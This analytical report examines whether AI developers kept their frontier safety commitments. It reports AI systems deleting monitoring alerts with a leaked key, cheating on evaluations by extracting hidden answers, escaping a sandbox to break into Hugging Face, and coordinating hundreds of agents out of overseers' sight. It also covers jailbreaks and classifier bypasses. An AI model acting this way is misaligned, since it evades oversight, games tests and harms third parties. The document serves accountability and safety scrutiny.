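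In another scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that OpenAI had mistakenly exposed in a log, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar tricks without success. This was a small example of a model getting around monitoring, which is the risk the framework addresses.

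OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* also advertised that the model had improved video games "autonomously over millions of tokens". This is weak evidence of autonomy because the company kept the model going with preset prompts such as "fix the bug".

Other results support OpenAI. The model solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, the test closest to the definition of long-range autonomy because it requires planning, keeping to constraints and recovering from errors across a whole operation. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to, and the testers had to restart it. The Cyber Range results are also less impressive than they look, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, and the networks have no defenders who might notice and interrupt it.

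METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Report* also provided some outside evidence, finding that this earlier model's improvement was in line with the existing trend. METR judged that if the trend continued, development over the following six months would pose low risk for the threats it studied. GPT-5.3-Codex came out within that period. But METR could not rule out a break in the trend, and it based its judgment partly on information from OpenAI.

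The evidence suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex probably fell short of the full definition, which describes a complete attack with no human direction, but it does not rule the ability out. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and Mowshowitz argues that it should have applied the same standard to autonomy. The framework doesn't strictly require this, since long-range autonomy is a research category with no High level of its own. Still, the threat combines cyber capability with autonomy, and it is hard to see why OpenAI should take precautions when it is uncertain about the first but drop them when it is uncertain about the second.

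OpenAI also said it had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but nonzero rates of covert deceptive behavior. When told to sabotage machine-learning work, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 in Apollo's tests, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The tasks were short and sandboxed, but Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument is of this kind, because it relies on the model's lack of autonomy.

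OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy is untested. Critics later cited a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI models as proof of such autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), but the intrusion involved newer models.

### What OpenAI did with later models

In February, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, from March 2026, covers the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. That card and the *GPT-5.5* card, published in April, both have a section called "Misalignment risks and internal deployment". The section's presence is not evidence that the safeguards existed, because OpenAI used the same section in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to explain why it did not need them.

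By July, one of OpenAI's two arguments for GPT-5.3-Codex had become stronger and the other weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, but reports that the two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could not carry out attacks autonomously from start to finish against hardened targets. That is more direct evidence about autonomy than a Terminal-Bench score. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for in programming tasks, though it still did so rarely. The more often a model does this, the more OpenAI's case depends on the model being unable to do serious damage.

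OpenAI's meaning had evidently not become widely known. In her July article, Nolan still wrote that a High cyber rating should trigger, among other things, protection against deceptive or unpredictable behavior during heavy internal use. She mentioned the autonomy condition only as OpenAI's position in the February dispute.

### Claude Opus 4 and the definition of ASL-4

OpenAI's critics said that it had read a condition into its framework. Anthropic's critics made a different complaint in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. They said it had dropped a promise from its policy without fulfilling it. The first version of the policy set out the requirements for ASL-3 and promised that Anthropic would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next set of rules would be ready before a model needed them.

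Anthropic replied that it had defined the next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and had ruled out that Opus 4 reached either. The dates support its claim that it had defined the thresholds.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Version 1.0 of the policy promises a definition of ASL-4 by the time Anthropic reaches ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Version 2.1 adds the CBRN-4 threshold and divides the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
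| May 14, 2025 | Version 2.2 takes effect, without the 2023 promise |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

Anthropic published both thresholds about seven weeks before the release, so it did not invent them to answer its critics. It also needed them to decide whether ASL-3 was enough for Opus 4, because they defined which capabilities would require more than ASL-3.

However, a safety level in the 2023 policy included both a threshold of danger and the measures that Anthropic would take against that danger. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic said it expected the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerned substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program, to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it left the details for a later update. Despite its number, the AI R&D-4 threshold did not require ASL-4 safeguards. It concerned a model that could fully automate the work of a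 junior researcher at Anthropic, and it required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

Anthropic had defined when a model would need more than ASL-3, but not what the company would then do. That falls short of the most natural reading of the 2023 promise, but it did not breach the policy in force when Opus 4 came out, because that policy no longer contained the promise. People who had trusted the original version can still fairly complain that Anthropic changed its mind.

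The reply's factual claim, that Opus 4 was below both thresholds, is untested. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the Midas Project's monitoring, gives a reason to want outside evidence. It quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

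### Labels and categories

Google explained the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public, not just a few testers, could already use the model, so this was not a good explanation. In 2023, Google and other companies had also promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public releases of frontier models, with no exception for experimental ones. Google's reply concerned only disclosure. The label could not have excused a missing safeguard, because calling a release experimental does not reduce the harm a user could do with it.

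A second dispute with Google was about what counts as a new model. In February 2026, the company updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, Google added that additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch.

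Google's first answer overlooks that the condition is about performance, and a mode that lets the same model reason for longer can perform much better. The second answer would satisfy the condition if true, but outsiders cannot check it because Google did not publish the evaluations. Gallagher suspects from the timing that the updated mode was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later. Whether she is right would not matter much under the quoted wording.

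xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on a model's purpose. In August 2025, its framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do, than when it only chats. She mentions no exemption for coding models in the framework, and if there was none, xAI had simply made an exception for itself.

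### A test for wording defenses

A condition is a more credible excuse for missing safeguards if the developer published it before the release in question. A company with a finished model to sell has a strong reason to prefer whichever reading of its framework lets it go ahead. If it commits to the condition earlier, critics can object while the rule is still easy to change, and they have less reason to suspect the company of fitting the rule to the model.

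For GPT-5.3-Codex, the answer depends on what counts as publishing the condition. OpenAI had published the words "in conjunction with" ten months earlier, but as part of its description of a risk. It first published them as a limit on its duty on February 5, in the card for the model that needed the limit, so the condition fails the test. It fails more clearly if large-scale internal use had already begun, because the relevant date for that duty is when such use starts.

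OpenAI could have avoided the problem by adding one sentence to the framework before it released the model. It knew the text was ambiguous before it published the card, because it wrote that it had "recently realized" this. The framework has a procedure for amendments, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation. The framework also lets the group decide unclear cases, but only about whether a model is covered, not about which safeguards a covered model needs. If OpenAI had amended the framework first, critics would probably have accused it of weakening its policy rather than breaking it.

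Mowshowitz points out that enforcing the framework here means punishing OpenAI for making a good commitment and for being honest about not meeting it. The ambiguity came to light partly because OpenAI described it in its system card, and a company with a vaguer framework would have had nothing to admit. The test reduces this problem a little because it lets a developer loosen a strict rule as long as it does so openly and in advance, but it can't remove the incentive to write vague rules.

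Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement. Anthropic passes it for Opus 4 because it published both the new thresholds and the policy that dropped the old promise before the release. But the final version had been in force for only eight days, and a developer could pass by deleting any commitment a week before releasing a model that would break it. Early publication also doesn't show that the model falls outside the condition. Google's rule about performance gains was in its framework before the Deep Think update, and the dispute was over whether Google had followed it.

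## Does it count if the model was tested without safeguards or with unusual effort?

A developer that uses the elicitation defense accepts that its model did something dangerous but objects to the test conditions. It might object that the testers turned off the model's refusals or let it reason for much longer than any customer could. The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several experts thought this put at least one of the models at Critical, the level at which OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

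### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model that completes a task is capable of it, even if testers had to work hard to get it to succeed. Failure under weak elicitation doesn't show that the capability is absent, because the model may have refused, run out of time, lacked a tool or deliberately held back, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some invented numbers show how much more a pass can reveal than a failure, especially on a hasty test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability would pass a careful test 90% of the time and a hasty one 30% of the time, and a model without it would never pass either. A pass on either test would therefore prove that the model has the ability. Failing the careful test would lower the chance that it has the ability to about 9%, while failing the hasty test would lower it only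 to about 41%.

In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound" and commits to testing at the highest settings, with the best tools available, on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It aims to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so the right amount of effort depends on the attacker's access. For instance, if OpenAI planned to release a model's weights, attackers would try fine-tuning the model, so its testers should too.

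The defense can still succeed when testers give a model help that the threshold rules out. In ExploitGym, the test that the OpenAI models were taking in July, the model receives a known software vulnerability and an input that triggers it, then must produce a working exploit. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can find unknown vulnerabilities. Removing refusals is different because it only reveals what the model can already do.

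### Eleven hours or 270

How evaluators score a test can matter as much as how they run it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it planted exploits in its draft submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

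| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research, and not Critical in self-improvement.

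Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense when testing how well a model does ordinary software work, but less sense when testing how well it can hack. A model that breaks into its own test to read the answers has failed the task, but it has also shown a skill that a cybersecurity evaluator would want to know about. Roughly the same thing happened in July, on a much larger scale.

### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for Sol

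A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can create, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened and critical systems in actual use. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have deliberately made difficult to attack. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

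The GPT-5.6 system card, dated July 9, rates Sol as High. To rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI gave Sol a large compute budget and had it look for flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. Sol kept up research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, some of which gave it partial control over a program. But it did not produce a working exploit of critical severity against any of the programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

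Because OpenAI put in so much effort, this failure is decent evidence against the exploit route. It has less bearing on the attack route, where most of the evidence came from outside testers. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Sol could solve 7 of 11 long attack scenarios on a benchmark where the earlier model had solved none. But Sol still struggled against hardened targets and in coordinating an operation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

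Irregular's results also show that finding a zero-day is not enough for a Critical rating. Sol found several in current products, including serious ones in widely used systems, and GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of them. OpenAI still treated both models as High.

According to the card, the UK institute caught Sol trying to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

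### The break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had carried out the intrusion Hugging Face reported five days earlier. The models had been working on ExploitGym in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | METR publishes its evaluation of Sol |
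| July 8–13 | OpenAI's models reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| July 9 | OpenAI's system card puts Sol at High |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion and discloses it |
| July 25 | Experts tell Fortune that the models may be Critical |
| August 7 | OpenAI restates that Sol is High and says it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the intrusion |
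| September 1 | OpenAI designates Astra Critical |

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the models' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then the agents could already get the answers to their tasks by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

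According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack didn't raise the agents' scores because the company's own version of the scorer didn't check how a model had obtained its answer. The ExploitGym results alone would not have revealed the most impressive hacking these models had done.

Two models took part. The main one, which OpenAI later called Internal Model 1, was a research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. It was about the same size as Sol, the other model, though OpenAI had described it in July as "even more capable". Agents running on Internal Model 1 worked out the main line of attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Sol played a smaller part. Some Sol agents copied small amounts of private data, and another repeated an attack that had already succeeded. When that agent tried to get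 broader access, Hugging Face's systems denied it.

OpenAI could not have accounted for the intrusion in the July 9 card because it did not yet know about it. It is fairer to ask what the company concluded once it knew.

### The question OpenAI did not answer

Nolan put the question to OpenAI for her July 25 article in Fortune. OpenAI did not respond to her specific questions, but a spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition supported that conclusion. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

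In an update three days later, OpenAI said that after completing its review, it would go over the matter with its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "under our Preparedness Framework". This suggested that a classification might follow.

The next classification OpenAI announced was for Astra, a different model that had not been involved in the intrusion. On August 7, after a few days of tests, it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It restated that Sol was High and did not mention the research model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, possibly the first such commitment by a leading AI company over cyber risk.

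Some reporting then overstated OpenAI's finding. On August 18, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI made the designation two weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026), which calls Astra "the first model we are designating at this level".

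### Refusals, reasoning and release plans

In its accounts of the intrusion, OpenAI stressed that the models had reduced refusals, that some had far more room to reason than its products allow, and that the research model was a prototype never meant for release. It was mostly explaining what had gone wrong and reassuring customers, for instance by saying that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. It did not argue that these three facts kept the models below Critical, but anyone making that argument would have to rely on them, because OpenAI gave no other details about the test conditions that would support it.

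The reduced refusals don't help OpenAI's rebuttal. Its framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol. The benchmark results OpenAI published for Astra also came from a less restricted version, configured for defensive security work, rather than the default that most customers get. If results obtained with fewer restrictions can support a Critical designation for Astra, OpenAI can't dismiss such results for the research model.

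A better version of this argument is that the test conditions changed what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. That matters for predicting accidents, but the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do. OpenAI's later tests show that inclination can be a poor guide to capability. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra, the model OpenAI designated Critical, never did.

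The extra reasoning is a slightly stronger objection. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason, and some had budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. A customer could not have reproduced those conditions with a single request. This would matter for the High threshold, which concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, since an attack that requires very expensive computation is hard to scale. But the definition of Critical doesn't include a cost limit. OpenAI also used large computation budgets when it ruled out Critical for Sol, and it would be odd to count such tests only when the model fails them.

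The weakest of the three points is that the research model was not for release. That would be a good answer to a complaint about missing misuse safeguards at the High level, which OpenAI must have in place only at release. But its duties at the Critical level apply during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", and this case shows why, since the research model harmed another company without ever being on sale.

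OpenAI might have a narrower argument that its framework didn't cover the prototype. The framework covers agents used only inside the company if they are a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A prototype about the size of Sol might not qualify. But OpenAI hasn't made this argument, and it would be hard to reconcile with the company's description of the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

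### Did the intrusion meet the definition?

Even if the test conditions are no excuse, the critics still have to show that the models' actions meet the definition of Critical, and they probably can't do that on the exploit route. The agents found and used several zero-days without human help, but Sol and GPT-5.5 had also found zero-days in testing. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. The July attacks mainly involved two companies' systems, and one of the more serious flaws that the agents used against OpenAI was already public, so it wasn't a zero-day. Johnston acknowledged the difficulty, telling Nolan that a model might first have to show that it could take control of a computer at the deepest level of its operating system.

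The critics have a much better case on the attack route. The agents got from a closed test environment to private data on another company's servers, and they chose that target themselves, without needing even a general instruction to attack it. OpenAI's framework gives operations that use new zero-days as an example of a "novel" strategy, and OpenAI called the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

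OpenAI reported in its July 9 card that Sol could not complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Seven weeks later, it wrote in its technical report that the intrusion had shown that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is the most damaging sentence for OpenAI in the whole dispute, because "hardened" is the framework's own word. OpenAI may have meant it loosely. The passage is a warning to other companies' security teams, and part of the agents' access came from other people's carelessness, which suggests that the targets weren't hardened in every respect. But OpenAI hasn't said that it used the word differently from the framework.

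OpenAI's best reply is that many agents were involved. The definition requires "a model" to be capable of the attack, and OpenAI says the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any of them might have alone. This is a strong point for Sol, because Sol agents made up only part of a mixed group and the other model did most of the difficult work. The group's success is therefore weak evidence of what Sol could do without the other model.

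The reply is weaker for the research model. OpenAI had trained that model to work with other agents, and an attacker with access to it could run a thousand copies, as OpenAI did. The framework also calls for testing with the best available "scaffolds", the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. A system for sharing notes between copies is arguably a scaffold, even if the agents built it themselves. It seems natural to say that a model can carry out an attack if a thousand copies of it can do so without human direction.

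Some of the critics' other evidence matches a risk described in OpenAI's framework but not the threshold itself. In July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the framework lists the hacking of OpenAI's own infrastructure among the risks of a Critical model. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics objected when the company took a condition from the description of a risk and applied it to a duty, so they can't consistently treat a risk description as a threshold now.

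### What it took for Astra

OpenAI's reasons for designating Astra are the best available guide to where it sets the threshold. Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and built an exploit that could take over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Sol had failed to produce a working exploit of comparable severity in any program OpenAI tried.

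This supports OpenAI because it shows that the company will apply the Critical label to its own model, even to its own disadvantage, when the evidence is strong enough. It also shows that OpenAI used roughly the same standard in July and September. The card describing the test that Sol failed is dated before OpenAI knew of its part in the intrusion, so OpenAI did not invent a high bar afterwards to keep Sol below it.

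But OpenAI did not apply the definition to Astra literally either, at least judging by what it published.

| Part of the Critical definition | The July intrusion | Published results for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits | Several | Several |
| "All severity levels" | Unclear | Includes full control of a computer |
| "Many" hardened critical systems | Mainly two companies' systems | One browser and one operating system, plus tests on a browser component |
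| Whole attack on a hardened target | Yes, if OpenAI's "hardened" is taken at face value | Not reported |
| Without human help | Yes | OpenAI says Astra needs no step-by-step guidance, but experts led the main assessments |

One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI presumably reasoned that a model able to break two of the best-defended kinds of software could break plenty of others, and it may have had more evidence than it published. Generalizing this way is a sensible use of the definition, since nobody can test a model against every system. But if two targets were enough to suggest a general ability in Astra, OpenAI can't dismiss the research model's July attack just because it involved only a few systems.

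OpenAI's reasoning about Astra also focuses on the exploit route. The case for rating the research model Critical rests on the attack route, and a model might qualify by that route without being able to break a hardened browser. OpenAI hasn't published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether a model qualifies by the attack route, so they can't cite Astra's results to show that the research model fell short of Critical.

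### The model without a classification

OpenAI did not classify the research model in its July disclosure or the updates to it, its August posts, the main text of the technical report or the September 1 announcement about Astra. It called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it evidently had not given the research model that label by then. But the lack of a Critical designation doesn't mean that OpenAI assessed the model and found it below the threshold. OpenAI announced such a finding for Sol, but not for the research model in any of these documents.

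The omission is hard to justify under OpenAI's own approach. After a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra, and that was enough for it to impose stricter controls and make a public announcement. The research model had taken part in a real attack that OpenAI called unprecedented. OpenAI should at least have explained how it ruled out Critical for that model, or said that it couldn't.

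OpenAI did much of what a Critical designation would have required, though later than it might have. It stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25 and restricted access to its weights. So if the model was Critical, the breach probably occurred in the weeks before that. OpenAI has a partial excuse for those weeks, because it can't halt work over an ability it hasn't yet discovered, and it discovers such abilities through cyber evaluations.

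The excuse is weaker for late June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff traced suspicious activity on June 27 to agents in an evaluation and decided that they did not need to stop it. By July 5, responders had found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, the day before agents got back onto the internet. This doesn't prove that the model was Critical, but it was a good reason to ask whether it was. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

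OpenAI's claim that Sol is below Critical is untested. The outside results in the July card are consistent with it, and Sol's minor role in the intrusion doesn't contradict it, but OpenAI's August statement only repeated its earlier assessment. OpenAI made no such claim about the research model. Even if everything OpenAI said about the test conditions is true, it doesn't show that the research model was below the threshold.

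Retesting the research model could settle much of this. OpenAI encrypted the model and moved it to restricted storage, and did not report deleting it. The company could therefore run it, under today's stricter controls, on the same browser and operating system used to assess Astra. It could also test whether a group of copies can still carry out a whole attack on a hardened network built for the purpose.

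## Were the required safeguards already in place?

A developer that uses the safeguards defense can concede that its model reached the threshold, or might have, and reply that the protections its framework requires were already in place. But the protections it cites may not be the required ones. For example, a company may have an excellent filter on its public chatbot when its framework requires something else, such as a system that monitors the model's work on the company's own computers.

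For this rebuttal to succeed, the developer has to show that the safeguard existed when the duty applied, was the kind the threshold requires, and worked where the risk arose. The disputes over Anthropic and xAI are mostly about whether safeguards existed and how strong they were. OpenAI had a different problem after the Hugging Face intrusion, because the safeguards it vouched for protected its products, while the danger was in its research systems.

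### What Anthropic put around Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy called for safeguards that would make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its CBRN abilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone build and use a CBRN weapon, then put significant obstacles in the way. The report acknowledges that others might read the phrase more strictly, as covering unlikely routes too or as demanding safeguards that never fail.

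Anthropic assumed that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak, which gets around the safeguards on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse. Anthropic designed its protections to make these jailbreaks hard to find and quick to fix.

The most important protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Slower, more powerful classifiers later review conversations for signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires contractors to watch forums and black markets. It expects to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days. Customers with a legitimate need can apply to use the model without the real-time blocking.

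The best evidence for the classifiers came from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. But Anthropic ran the challenge on earlier classifiers. It warned that the ones it deployed, which were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, might be less robust. In automated tests with known jailbreaks, a near-final version blocked 99.7% of attempts. Human testers still found several techniques that worked, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

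Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak of the system would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less, which is 73 days a year at the upper end. On Anthropic's reading of its policy, demonstrating one such jailbreak therefore doesn't show a breach of the policy. A critic would have to show that jailbreaks were common or that Anthropic was slow to fix them. A stricter reader could answer that the policy also required tests showing that attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent help, which is hard to reconcile with a jailbreak being available 73 days a year.

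ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because the weights are so large. But according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from AI Lab Watch, the security standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic added that exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, so its safeguards may meet the requirement only because the requirement was narrowed.

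The same post described Anthropic's evidence on misuse as decent, though short of a full safety case. It said there was almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards, and the company's compliance over Deep Think may have depended on them. Anthropic's claim that its deployed safeguards met the standard is untested, but Anthropic published enough for outsiders to challenge it.

### Grok 4 and the missing date

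xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported eight days later that the company had not published a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the release. With its safeguards removed, the model scored at least 60% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert average. Because of the model's strong biology and chemistry abilities, xAI said, it had deployed filters against biological and chemical weapons "across all product surfaces". In the company's own tests, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks.

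The card covers versions of Grok 4 "now available" but doesn't give the date when the filters began. An anonymous member of the forum LessWrong tested the model on July 10 and 11 and reported the results in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). On July 15 the tester added that some basic filters for chemical and biological requests had appeared, but that the methods in the post still worked. This suggests that xAI launched Grok 4 without the filters and added some within a week. One person's tests can't establish which safeguards xAI was running, but xAI could resolve the question by publishing the date it turned the filters on.

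xAI's safety adviser Dan Hendrycks did answer the critics, but on another point. According to Futurism, he called it "false" to suggest that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities. A company can test a model thoroughly and still release it without a filter.

It would be hard to show that the July gap breached xAI's Risk Management Framework. The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI published the framework and the card together, so critics can't hold the July launch to the August text. xAI also didn't claim in the card that the filters had been there from the start. Its claim about August is untested. AI Lab Watch complained that xAI hadn't explained what its "filters" were and that Grok 4 didn't refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, but acknowledged that this might be deliberate if xAI had aimed narrow filters at the steps it considered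 most critical.

### The claimed bypass of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of trusted organizations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, for defensive security work. Fable 5 has classifiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. When they block a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles it.

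Shortly after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, which run separately. It said that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the examples, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

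Anthropic is right that a model's refusals and its classifiers are different layers, and that beating one doesn't mean beating the other. But if Fable 5 wrote any of the text in the screenshots, the classifiers let that text through, either because it was harmless or by mistake. The fact that the layers are separate doesn't show which, so Anthropic's reply depends on its untested judgment that the answers were of no real use to an attacker.

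Pliny also published what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. This has little bearing on the safeguards, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts itself and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

### Did the bypass claim lead to the US order?

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1. Despite the timing, the evidence suggests that the government was responding to a different bypass from the one in Pliny's posts.

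In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Later that month, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government became aware of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

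Journalists traced the order to the same report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11, and CyberScoop also attributes the controls to Amazon's findings. Neither Anthropic's two statements nor the Axios article mentions Pliny. At least five other companies also called officials, so someone may have mentioned the posts, but there is no evidence that the posts influenced the order.

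The Amazon report is a better test of Anthropic's safeguards than Pliny's screenshots because Anthropic accepts that the bypass worked, though it calls the bypass minor. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says Amazon's technique got responses to requests within that margin but did not unlock the dangerous abilities the margin protects. Anthropic also said that weaker public models could do the same things, but that concerns the marginal risk of releasing Fable 5, not whether the safeguards held.

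Most of what Amazon's researchers got from the model fits Anthropic's description, since Anthropic doesn't intend to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The exploit code fits less well, because in its July list of what the classifiers should stop, Anthropic put exploit development under "high-risk dual use" and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the safeguards seem to have missed at least one output they should have caught, even if it was too simple to help a serious attacker.

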